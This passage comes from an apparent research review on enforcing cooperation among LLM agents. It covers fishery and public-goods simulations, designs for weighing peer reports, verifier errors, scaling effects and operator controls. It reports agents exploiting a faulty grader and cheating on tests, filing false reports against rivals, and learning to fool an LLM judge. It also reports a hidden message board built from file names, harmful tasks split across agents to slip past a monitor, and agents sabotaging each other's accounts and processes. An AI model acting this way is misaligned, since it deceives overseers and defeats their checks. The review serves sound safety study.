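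The results also conflict less than the headline figures suggest. Faulkner and colleagues found something close to SovSim's collapse whenever they fixed a competitive leader in place. Among Gemini agents with honest prompts, that leader took an average of 64.5 tons in the first month, and the lake never survived to the second. Every agent was allowed to request that much, so the leader didn't need a king's powers to do the same damage. In both studies, a single greedy agent with no limit on its catch could destroy the resource.

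A limit on the central agent can prevent much of this. GPT-5's groups lasted all 12 rounds under a boss, who could take only $30, but fewer than four rounds on average under a king. Borah compares the boss's limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but the limit is closer to regimentation because the boss can't break it.

Neither study tested a central enforcer. Rehm's single lawmaker and the ruler in the simulation by Dai and colleagues came closer, but in both cases the group could not replace the agent in charge.

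### Selfish leaders who helped

An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), found that selfish leaders can be good for a group. Its agents played Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers share a Martian base. Each round, they divide their time between maintaining the base and pursuing goals that earn them points. If the base fails, everyone loses. All the agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and every group had the same five personalities, ranging from slightly competitive (−15 degrees) to altruistic (60 degrees).

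The researchers then named one of the five as leader in the prompts, without giving it any extra powers. The more altruistic the leader was, the less often the base survived. Selfish leaders urged the others to maintain the base while doing little themselves. One told the group that "the Port's health comes first" but privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that altruists made weaker leaders because they were already contributing nearly all they could and had little to add when they led.

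This seems to contradict the fishery result, where competitive leaders were a disaster, but there the fixed competitive leader replaced an ordinary agent and then took a large part of the fish. In Port of Mars, the competitive agent was in the group whether or not it was named leader. Port of Mars therefore gives better evidence about the effect of leading, while the fishery shows more about the effect of having a greedy member. A selfish leader in Port of Mars also did less direct damage, since it mostly neglected maintenance that others could do instead.

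Having a leader did little to help the base survive in Port of Mars, even when everyone knew who the leader was. The base survived in 81% of games without a leader. The reported results work out at about 83% when everyone knew who the leader was, and about 67% when only the leader knew or when everyone except the leader knew.

### Testing an accountable enforcer

An enforcer is accountable if members can check what it does and act on what they find. Checking alone may not be enough. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the fund, but its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average under a king who could misreport. The subordinates could not remove or restrain the king. Elections on the lake let agents replace their leader, but no group elected a leader once and then had to keep it, so the study can't show how much the threat of replacement mattered.

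A direct test would give one agent on the lake the power to fine others and vary only how accountable it is. Every group would have the same mix of personalities, as in Port of Mars, and the program would choose the first enforcer at random. No agent could catch more than, say, 20 tons a month, so that a greedy enforcer couldn't empty the lake by itself. The enforcer would keep part of each fine, which gives it a reason to abuse its power. The experiment would need six conditions:

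- no leader or enforcer;
- a leader who announces a quota but cannot fine anyone;
- an enforcer who announces a quota and can fine anyone, serves for the whole run and keeps its records private;
- the same enforcer with a public record of every catch and fine;
- the same enforcer with private records, but with a monthly vote on whether to replace it;
- the same enforcer with both the public record and the vote.

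Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether the power to fine adds anything to leadership. If Hobbes is right, even the unaccountable enforcer should do better than the leader. Ostrom's work suggests that the clearest gains would come when members can both inspect the records and vote. Comparing the last four conditions would show whether any gains come from the record, the vote or the combination.

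Besides checking whether the fish survived, the researchers would need to measure each agent's income after fines and how often the enforcer fined agents that had kept to the quota. They should also report results for competitive and prosocial enforcers separately. If accountability restrains bad enforcers, it should help most when the first enforcer is competitive. The improvement should appear after the first vote if accountability works only by replacing bad enforcers.

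Such a test would need about 40 runs per condition to reliably distinguish a survival rate of 50% from one of 80%. Borah ran only five per model, and Faulkner and colleagues ran only ten per setting.

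## How enforcement can be turned against agents that comply

Even an enforcer that members can inspect and replace may punish the wrong agent, because it can only act on the information it has. In the simulated fisheries, a program usually recorded every catch exactly. A platform that hosts thousands of agents has no such record of misleading advertisements or broken promises, so it relies partly on reports from the agents. Agents can gain by filing false reports against their competitors.

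Ye and Steinhardt tested how much damage this does. They built three environments and based the rules of each on a real policy:

- On a social media site, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post. The rules come from Meta's advertising standards and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
- In a chatbot contest, pairs of agents answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and ban harmful content and breaches of privacy.
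- In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish. The rules come from a United Nations code of conduct and require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent can report others for breaking the rules. If the program removes an agent, that agent earns nothing more.

Half the agents in each run are inclined to break the rules. The researchers produced some of these violators by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code. Such training tends to make models misbehave more widely, even though it has nothing to do with advertising or fishing. They produced others with prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to telling it outright to misuse reports. The compliant half received matching training on good advice and secure code, or a friendly prompt.

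### Removal on any report

In the simplest design, any report removes the accused agent at once. With the retrained violators, this design removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators on the social media site and in the chatbot contest. Nobody had trained or told these violators to misuse reports, yet they filed far more false ones than compliant agents did. Some wrote in their reasoning that removing a competitor would help them. Language model agents in public goods games also often fined the wrong members, but for no apparent gain, whereas these violators benefited from their false reports.

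In the fishery, the same kind of violator mostly filed accurate reports, and the design worked better. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An agent on the social media site gains votes when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas an agent that overfishes hurts everyone, including other violators, so it is the one most worth removing. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing any agent from the fishery leaves more fish for the rest. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

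### Four ways to handle reports more carefully

The second design checks reports centrally. A small language model, the verifier, reads the accused agent's recent actions, the rules and the reporter's reason. The program removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But the reporter faces no penalty for a rejected report, so it can file another one in the next round.

The third design therefore also removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This deters false reports, but an honest agent that makes one mistake gets the same penalty as a habitual liar.

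The fourth design weights each report by the reporter's record. Every agent has a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed. The penalty in this design is f, the number that the verifier has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused, and the program calls the verifier only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is enough on its own, whereas a report from an agent with a poor record needs others to back it up. A false report lowers the reporter's influence but never removes it from the environment.

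With equal weights, an agent can make up for false reports by filing accurate ones. The fifth design penalises each false report more than the last. With a penalty factor k of 3, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second 6 and the third 9. Ye and Steinhardt also analysed an intermediate version in which every false report adds 3. The table applies each version to an agent with two valid and two false reports. The last column shows how many of 300 reports could be false without the agent's final score falling below 2/3.

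| Penalty | Formula | Score after two valid and two false reports | False reports possible in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | f | 4/7 = 0.57 | 100 |
| Fixed heavier penalty | 3f | 4/11 = 0.36 | 42 |
| Escalating penalty | 3(1 + 2 + … + f) | 4/14 = 0.29 | 9 |

Two reports from agents with this record are enough to trigger a check under the first two versions, but the escalating penalty requires three.

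### How the designs compared

Ye and Steinhardt ran all five designs in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of violator (one retrained and three prompted). Their score measures how quickly a design removes violators relative to compliant agents. A design that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of results are for retrained violators.

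| Design | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Check reports | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Weight by record, equal penalty | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Weight by record, escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 11 |

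Across the twelve settings, the escalating penalty came first in four and second in seven, and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Removing false reporters came first in five, more than any other design. In all five, the prompts encouraged violators to misuse reports, so the violators lied often and were removed. Against the retrained chatbots, the same design did worse than chance. A platform that doesn't know what kind of violator it faces therefore has good reason to choose the escalating penalty.

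The exact ranking is less certain. When the researchers varied k in a smaller test, the score in one setting was 3.13 at k = 3, 6.61 at k = 5 and 3.64 at k = 7, a variation they attributed to chance. Another language model decided which agents counted as violators, and a stronger judge agreed with it on only 81% to 89% of agents.

### Peers watch and a platform decides

The better designs are hybrids in which the agents watch each other, while a central platform judges the reports and removes offenders. This combines Ostrom's monitoring by users with Hobbes's central power. The escalating penalty for false reporters also resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but the platform removes rule-breakers after their first confirmed violation.

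The study doesn't show how much the peers contribute, because it has no condition in which the platform inspects agents without waiting for reports. Checking the same number of agents at random would be a useful comparison, since false reports couldn't influence which agents are checked.

An incident at Google DeepMind shows what can happen when agents can object to cheating but cannot punish it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems under a prompt that forbade cheating. After they had solved 37 honestly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. About 14% of the agents cheated, while 24% refused and tried to stop it by warning others, boycotting the work or filing complaints. The complaints went to a channel that nobody read during the run, and the agents had no way to remove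 a fraudulent solution or penalise its author. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent began cheating after deciding that the threat of rejection was a bluff.

A hybrid also needs agents that are willing to report, and models differ widely in this. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), agents worked in teams with a scripted teammate that admitted cheating on a coding task. Only 30% of the agents mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of cases and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team chat barely changed the overall rate (31%, compared with 29% without the auditor). Nobody had asked these agents to report each other, so an explicit instruction might raise the figures. If it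 didn't, a platform might hear about violations mainly from agents whose owners use the models that tend to report.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes one remedy, a bounty for any agent whose report an overseer confirms. But the bounty would also reward false reports that the overseer confirms by mistake.

### When the verifier is wrong

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show how bad those mistakes can be. They trained a model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and rewarded it for exposing breaches of 20 rules. A language model helped judge whether four of the rules had been broken, including one requiring the customer's confirmation before any booking or change. Two of the researchers labelled 207 of these cases by hand and found violations in 20%, while the judge found violations in 77%. The judge missed only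 four real violations, but 121 of its 159 findings were wrong.

In one version of the training, the number of breaches of the confirmation rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a simple program confirmed none of them. The model had apparently learned to trigger the judge's errors. An agent that earned bounties could similarly learn to make the judge report breaches by compliant agents.

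Ye and Steinhardt's verifier had only 0.6 billion parameters, but checking reports with it worked better than removing every reported agent in 11 of 12 settings, and equally well in the other. But half of their agents were inclined to break the rules, which makes a verifier's errors look less harmful than they would be in a mostly honest population. Suppose somebody reports every one of 1,000 agents, and the verifier catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant agents. If 500 agents are violators, the platform removes 450 of them and 25 compliant agents. If only 20 are violators, it removes 18 of them and 49 compliant agents, so nearly three-quarters of the agents it removes have done nothing wrong.

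Using a second model as a judge could prevent many of these errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as judges and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. If a platform removed an agent only when two different models found a violation, it would wrongly remove far fewer agents, but it would also miss more violators and pay for more checks.

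An agent can add to the platform's workload by filing many reports, because the central verifier has to spend time checking each one. In eight of the 12 settings, weighting reports by the reporter's record, combined with the escalating penalty, used less of the verifier's time than checking every report. In the other four, it used up to 71% more.

Some rules are much cheaper to check than others. A program can compare a catch with a quota at almost no cost, but deciding whether an advertisement is misleading takes a person or a language model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models often misjudge which rules a program can check, and that the model that misses the fewest violations also costs the most. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) suggests using a cheap verifier for most cases and an expensive one when the cheap one is unsure. A platform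 could reasonably use the expensive verifier before removing an agent.

### Honest mistakes and new names

The escalating penalty has a drawback that 15-round runs are too short to reveal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that it eventually drives the score of any agent with a steady share of false reports to zero. They present this as a strength, but it also applies to honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, its score is still 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000, compared with 0.86 under the fixed heavier penalty. Correct reports that the verifier wrongly rejects also count against the reporter. The platform would therefore gradually come to ignore its most active honest reporters unless it let old mistakes expire.

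Agents with bad records have a reason to open new accounts. Under the escalating penalty, an agent with two false reports needs 18 valid ones to get back to 2/3, which is where a new account would start. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this choice between preserving a reputation and exploiting it, and notes that new identities can be easy to create. An agent that expects to leave soon also has little reason to protect its reputation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller agent planned to take advantage of its buyers near the end of the game.

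False identities can also distort the records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, an open system for rating AI agents that is already in use. Removing ratings that seemed to come from fake accounts mainly left agents with no rating. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tying each agent's identity to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent may enter a market. That would make it harder to return under a new name, but someone would have to verify the owners.

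### A platform with something to gain

Ye and Steinhardt's platform applies the same procedure to every agent and gains nothing from who wins. A real platform might use a verifier built on the same model as some of the agents it judges, and the verifier might favour those agents. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compared answers to medical questions, every judging model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same kind of favouritism in all four models it used to judge customer service agents.

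Hiding which agent did what may help. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models stopped favouring their own work when they didn't know whose it was and its style gave no clue. Hiding identities should therefore work for a list of catches, but an advertisement's style might still reveal which model wrote it.

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes a public goods game with five agents, one of which served as leader throughout. The leader could fine the other members, and they could offer it payments. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, leaders told to maximise their own payoff fined free-riders 7.7 points on average, but only 1.8 if the free-rider had offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first fined free-riders 2.3 points, but only 0.7 if they had offered a payment. When offers and fines were private,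 leaders imposed higher fines on members who offered nothing, at every level of contribution, so agents that followed the rules without offering payments were at a disadvantage.

Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, by contrast, rarely offered payments, and their leaders were not comparably lenient towards those that did. But these leaders often imposed such heavy fines that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperating.

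Publishing every contribution, offer and fine did not solve the problem. With self-interested Luna leaders, allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 8.4% when the records were private and by 20.2% when they were public. One possible reason is that members could see from the public records that payments worked. Like the subordinates of Borah's kings, they could also see the abuse but had no way to replace the leader.

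## Whether small simulations predict large populations

Most experiments so far involve two to twelve agents, and the agents in a group usually run on the same model. An online platform might host thousands of agents that belong to different companies. In a larger group, each agent bears less of the harm it does, and a bad habit can spread to more agents, so results from small groups may not hold for large ones.

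### Groups of up to 256

Querying hundreds of language models in every round is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this cost in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by asking each model for its strategies in advance. They explained a game to the model and asked for either a selfish strategy or a "collective" one, which puts the group first. The model described the strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which played all 20 rounds.

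A strategy can depend on how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not on which ones. Agents can't talk, punish each other or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues intend this to model anonymous users of a shared online service. They note that AI crawlers competing for training data have already knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. The first is a public goods game that doubles all contributions. The second is a collective risk game in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The third is a common-pool resource game in which the resource regrows after each harvest.

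Small groups were a poor guide to large ones. In the common-pool resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and collective strategies. In groups of 64, even purely collective Gemini groups scored only 50%, where 0% is the worst total the game allows and 100% is the best. Purely collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size up to 256. Large groups can evidently cooperate without an enforcer if every member is trying to, but a trial with four agents wouldn't have shown which models could do so.

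Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. The users' agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares scores with another user and is more likely to copy that user's choices the better the other did. The pressure to copy success is mild. A user with the worst possible score copies one with the best possible score 73% of the time, compared with 50% when their scores are equal. The table shows the state of the population after 2,000 generations.

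| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributed token returns half a token to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 tokens in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half the users choose collective agents, one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective agents, but practically no groups of 64 will. The high scores of these all-collective groups attract imitators.

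These results cast doubt on a hopeful finding from *CoopEval*, where selection among agents in repeated games with two or three players led to almost full cooperation. Willis's agents also stayed with the same partners for 20 rounds, but with 64 players that wasn't enough to sustain cooperation.

The simulation doesn't show that every large group needs a central enforcer, because it leaves out the chat, gossip and sanctions that supporters of self-governance rely on. The multiplier also stayed at two as the groups grew, which diluted each contributor's return. Some shared goods, such as a published bug fix, are worth as much to their author no matter how many others use them.

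### Conformity and the spread of cheating

A group's size can even reverse which option it settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also used the naming game, in which agents gain by choosing the same word. They measured how likely a model was to pick each of two words after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. In one case, individual Llama agents leaned towards one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

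Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably, and at a certain size chance stopped affecting the outcome. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. A large population may therefore be more predictable than a small one, but testing only a handful of agents can lead to the wrong prediction.

The majority's influence on an agent doesn't seem to weaken as the group grows. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice between two opinions depends on what the rest of its group thinks, in groups of 20 to 500. The influence was about as strong in the larger groups as in the smaller ones, or slightly stronger.

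Agents in those two studies had nothing to gain by deviating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested rule-breaking that brings a reward. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent that cheated could pass every test. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

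Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated if it contained a cheat that the automatic checker had accepted. Even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

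Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised. Copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

Publicising a teammate's punishment taught other agents to commit the offence, because the record showed how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Supporters of enforcement would expect the punishment to deter others. This problem should be smaller in a fishery, where every agent already knows how to overfish. The effect of seeing an offence accepted could carry over more easily, because agents that see a large catch go unpunished may conclude that the group allows it.

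To study larger populations, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody labelled any submission as accepted or rejected. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

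A norm that spreads by imitation is therefore fragile, because agents can copy a breach as easily as good behaviour. Good examples did little to protect these networks. Each network included 64 planted honest agents that submitted correct code, but cheating still reached 30% when those agents stayed silent. In a separate experiment with no cheat to copy, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

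Speaking up worked better, as cheating reached only 12% when the honest agents in the networks warned the others that the test was faulty. This supports Ostrom's view that members can uphold a rule by talking, but the timing mattered. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had ruled on the cheat yet, and 82% did if the checker had already accepted it. A central checker that makes mistakes can therefore undo a norm that members would otherwise have upheld. The DeepMind agents that objected to cheating faced the same difficulty, since the faulty grader was already accepting fraudulent solutions.

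### What agents do on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where every account is meant to be an AI agent, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined whether agents there correct each other. Of 39,026 posts, 18.4% contained language that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to". Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to warn against the content, which Manik and Wang interpret as an early form of norm enforcement.

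However, most of the instructions went unchallenged. The data contains only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts can't have received a warning. Counting keywords is also a crude way to find risky instructions, since "run" can introduce something harmless. The data also doesn't show whether any agent followed an instruction or changed its behaviour after a warning.

Agents on Moltbook rarely answer criticism. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the site with similar Reddit forums from before chatbots were common. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The program that detected challenges was less accurate on Moltbook, but the difference remained after correcting for this.

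Much of the difference seems to come from the platform's design, because a rebuke can't enforce a norm if the agent that broke it never sees the rebuke. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4 showed signs of clarifying or correcting its comment 41% of the time when it could see the challenge and 8% of the time when it couldn't.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks. Agents could downvote a comment without losing anything, but only 1,084 comments received a downvote. Second-order free-riding alone can't explain this, because there was no loss to avoid. Agents also had little reason to vote, as they shared no resource and nothing depended on the result.

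Limits set by the platform had more effect. When Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions they took that day fell by 88%, from about 33 to 4. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the platform made it a step in the checklist they follow. Regimentation seems to have worked better than norms, although Zerhoudi and colleagues could only compare behaviour before and after each change.

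A written ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum produced a less clear result. The number of such posts fell by 83%, but the forum's other traffic fell too, so their share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share later rose to 53% after the platform changed other rules.

Moltbook's agents have many owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 accounts on X, nearly all of which controlled a single agent. But the agents download the same checklist from the platform and work through it, by default every 30 minutes. Because they take much of their direction from this one file, Moltbook is a poor model of a market where each owner gives its agent its own goal.

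### Whether the agents follow norms at all

The small experiments have problems that more agents wouldn't fix. Bin Tareaf, whose agents often contributed less when they could punish each other, also compared agents' behaviour with published results for people. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round of the public goods game, but none did by the tenth. People typically contribute less as the rounds go on, while seven of the models ended up contributing more than they had at the start. A simple program that contributes more when others do matched the human decline more closely than ten of the models did.

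This mismatch weakens arguments that apply evidence about people to agents, including Ostrom's findings on fisheries and Fehr and Gächter's on punishment. It also means that a short demonstration can look convincingly human when a longer one wouldn't. It doesn't invalidate the experiments as evidence about agents, since agents needn't behave like people.

Trivial details can greatly change how agents behave, which is a more serious problem for prediction. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two options. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama-3.1. Changes to presentation made a clear difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while about half of the changes to content did. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. If thousands of owners write their own prompts,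 such effects might average out, or conformity might amplify them.

The order of a list can also make agents appear to have negotiated a convention. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, when every agent saw the names in the same order, six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of those models needed 75 to 129 interactions.

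Agents may contribute because it pays or because they copy each other, so even stable cooperation doesn't prove that a group has a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, therefore asked agents about their expectations. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each per round. After each round, every agent privately reported what it considered a typical contribution and what it considered an acceptable one.

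The agents' answers grew more alike over time. In three of the four models, agents that had given less than they had called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. This suggests that expectations guided behaviour, but the program included each agent's answers in its later prompts, so the agent may have been following a number it had just read. Asking the questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model.

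Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. When the group had already played 20 rounds, the newcomers contributed almost as much as everyone else within five more. When it had played only ten rounds before they joined, some of the gap remained. An established norm can apparently raise the contributions of newcomers with lower standards, but no one had instructed these newcomers to free-ride, as a selfish owner might instruct an agent to do.

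Anagnou and Salge prefer to test for norms without asking agents what they think. They count a pattern of behaviour as a norm if members converge on it, if it depends (or once depended) on members' power to reward or punish each other, and if similar groups can settle on different patterns. The large populations simulated by Flint and colleagues fail the last condition because they always settle on the same word. Removing the power to reward and punish also directly tests whether a group needs sanctions. Gupta and colleagues did this by switching off punishment, but only with rule-based agents.

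Anagnou and Salge also object that experimenters decide what is at stake for the agents. When a prompt tells agents to maximise their points, the results depend largely on the payoffs and reveal little about what the agents would otherwise treat as important. In real use, an owner might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither aim has a score. The experiments may exaggerate how tempted such agents are to defect. They are probably a better guide to agents whose owners tell them to maximise a single number.

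### Current models and many owners

Much of the evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. The original fishery results come from GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and the donor game used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares the studies that come closest to a large deployment in late 2026. "Reason to defect" means an agent could gain by free-riding or breaking the rules.

| Setting | Agents in one group | Models | Separate owners | Reason to defect |
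|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games between strategy programs | Up to 256 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Simulated | Yes |
| Networks of coding agents | 256 | GPT-5.6 Luna | No | Yes |
| Public goods game with a leader who could take payments | 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes |
| Moltbook | Over 100,000 | Mostly unknown | Yes | Little |

None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 in a large population where the agents have real owners with conflicting goals and something to lose. Only Moltbook has real owners, and only the first two settings combine large groups with a reason to defect.

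It is hard to predict how newer models would change the results because current models differ so much. When Vaid showed agents a single accepted cheat, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated jumped from 9% to 86%, while among GPT-5.6 Terra agents it went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This difference between Claude and GPT models may not hold in other settings. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

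## Who could enforce rules on agents with many owners

Who can enforce a rule on real agents depends largely on who controls the systems they use. One company may run all the agents, a platform may host agents that belong to many owners, or agents may deal with each other on an open network that nobody hosts. The table shows who could do the four jobs of enforcement in each case.

| Job | One operator | Platform | Open network |
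|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the rules | The operator | The platform, through its terms of use | The parties to each deal, within the law |
| Watches | The operator, which can record everything | The platform, but only on its own service | Each agent, but only its own dealings |
| Judges breaches | The operator | The platform | Each agent for itself, or a court |
| Imposes penalties | The operator can block an action or shut an agent down | The platform can limit, suspend or remove an agent | Others can refuse to deal with the agent, and a court can order its owner to pay |

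### A fleet with one operator

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent was responsible for dividing the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. They submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

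Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access and could reach the model, the database and the repository only through a gateway that Anthropic controlled. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. An operator with such a gateway can also stop an agent by closing its connection.

The agents had their own machines because sharing one had failed. When 100 agents used a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. Dividing up the resource solved the problem, much as Hardin suggested fencing pasture, and a single owner can do this without anyone else's consent.

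Microsoft also relies on controls outside the model for an agent that helps run cloud services. According to Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, the company moved control into the software around the agent because human review of its actions limited its autonomy, while permanent access rights increased the risk.

An operator with full power over its agents can still miss what they do together. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and used file names in a compromised system as a hidden message board. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents later set it up again. The company had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show what working monitors would have missed.

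Anderson also describes a hacking group that got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. A monitor that checks one agent at a time can't easily find harm that is spread across many.

Owners can also set their own agents against each other by mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model were each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled. A single owner can end such a fight by changing the agents' instructions, but nobody can change the instructions of all the agents when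 they belong to rival firms.

### A platform that hosts many owners' agents

A platform decides which agents get in and what they can do there, though it can't rewrite their instructions. Amazon used this power to block Muse, and Moltbook used it to cap what new agents could do on their first day. The power applies only on the platform itself, so an agent that one platform removes can carry on elsewhere.

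Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems that would extend this reach. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which control what happens on the road whoever is driving, unlike driver training, which improves the drivers themselves.

One proposal is to give agents their own entrance to a service, called an agent channel. If a malicious prompt starts to spread from agent to agent, the service can close that entrance without shutting out people. Agents would have a reason to use it if it were faster or had looser limits than the human one. Chan and colleagues warn that this incentive may weaken as agents get better at using websites made for people.

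Each running copy of an agent that works for one user would also carry a unique ID. Naming the model isn't enough, because two copies of it can have different owners and behave differently. A login already identifies an account on one service, but an ID could connect an agent's conduct across several services and link the agent to any helpers it creates. The ID needs cryptographic protection so that other agents can't forge it.

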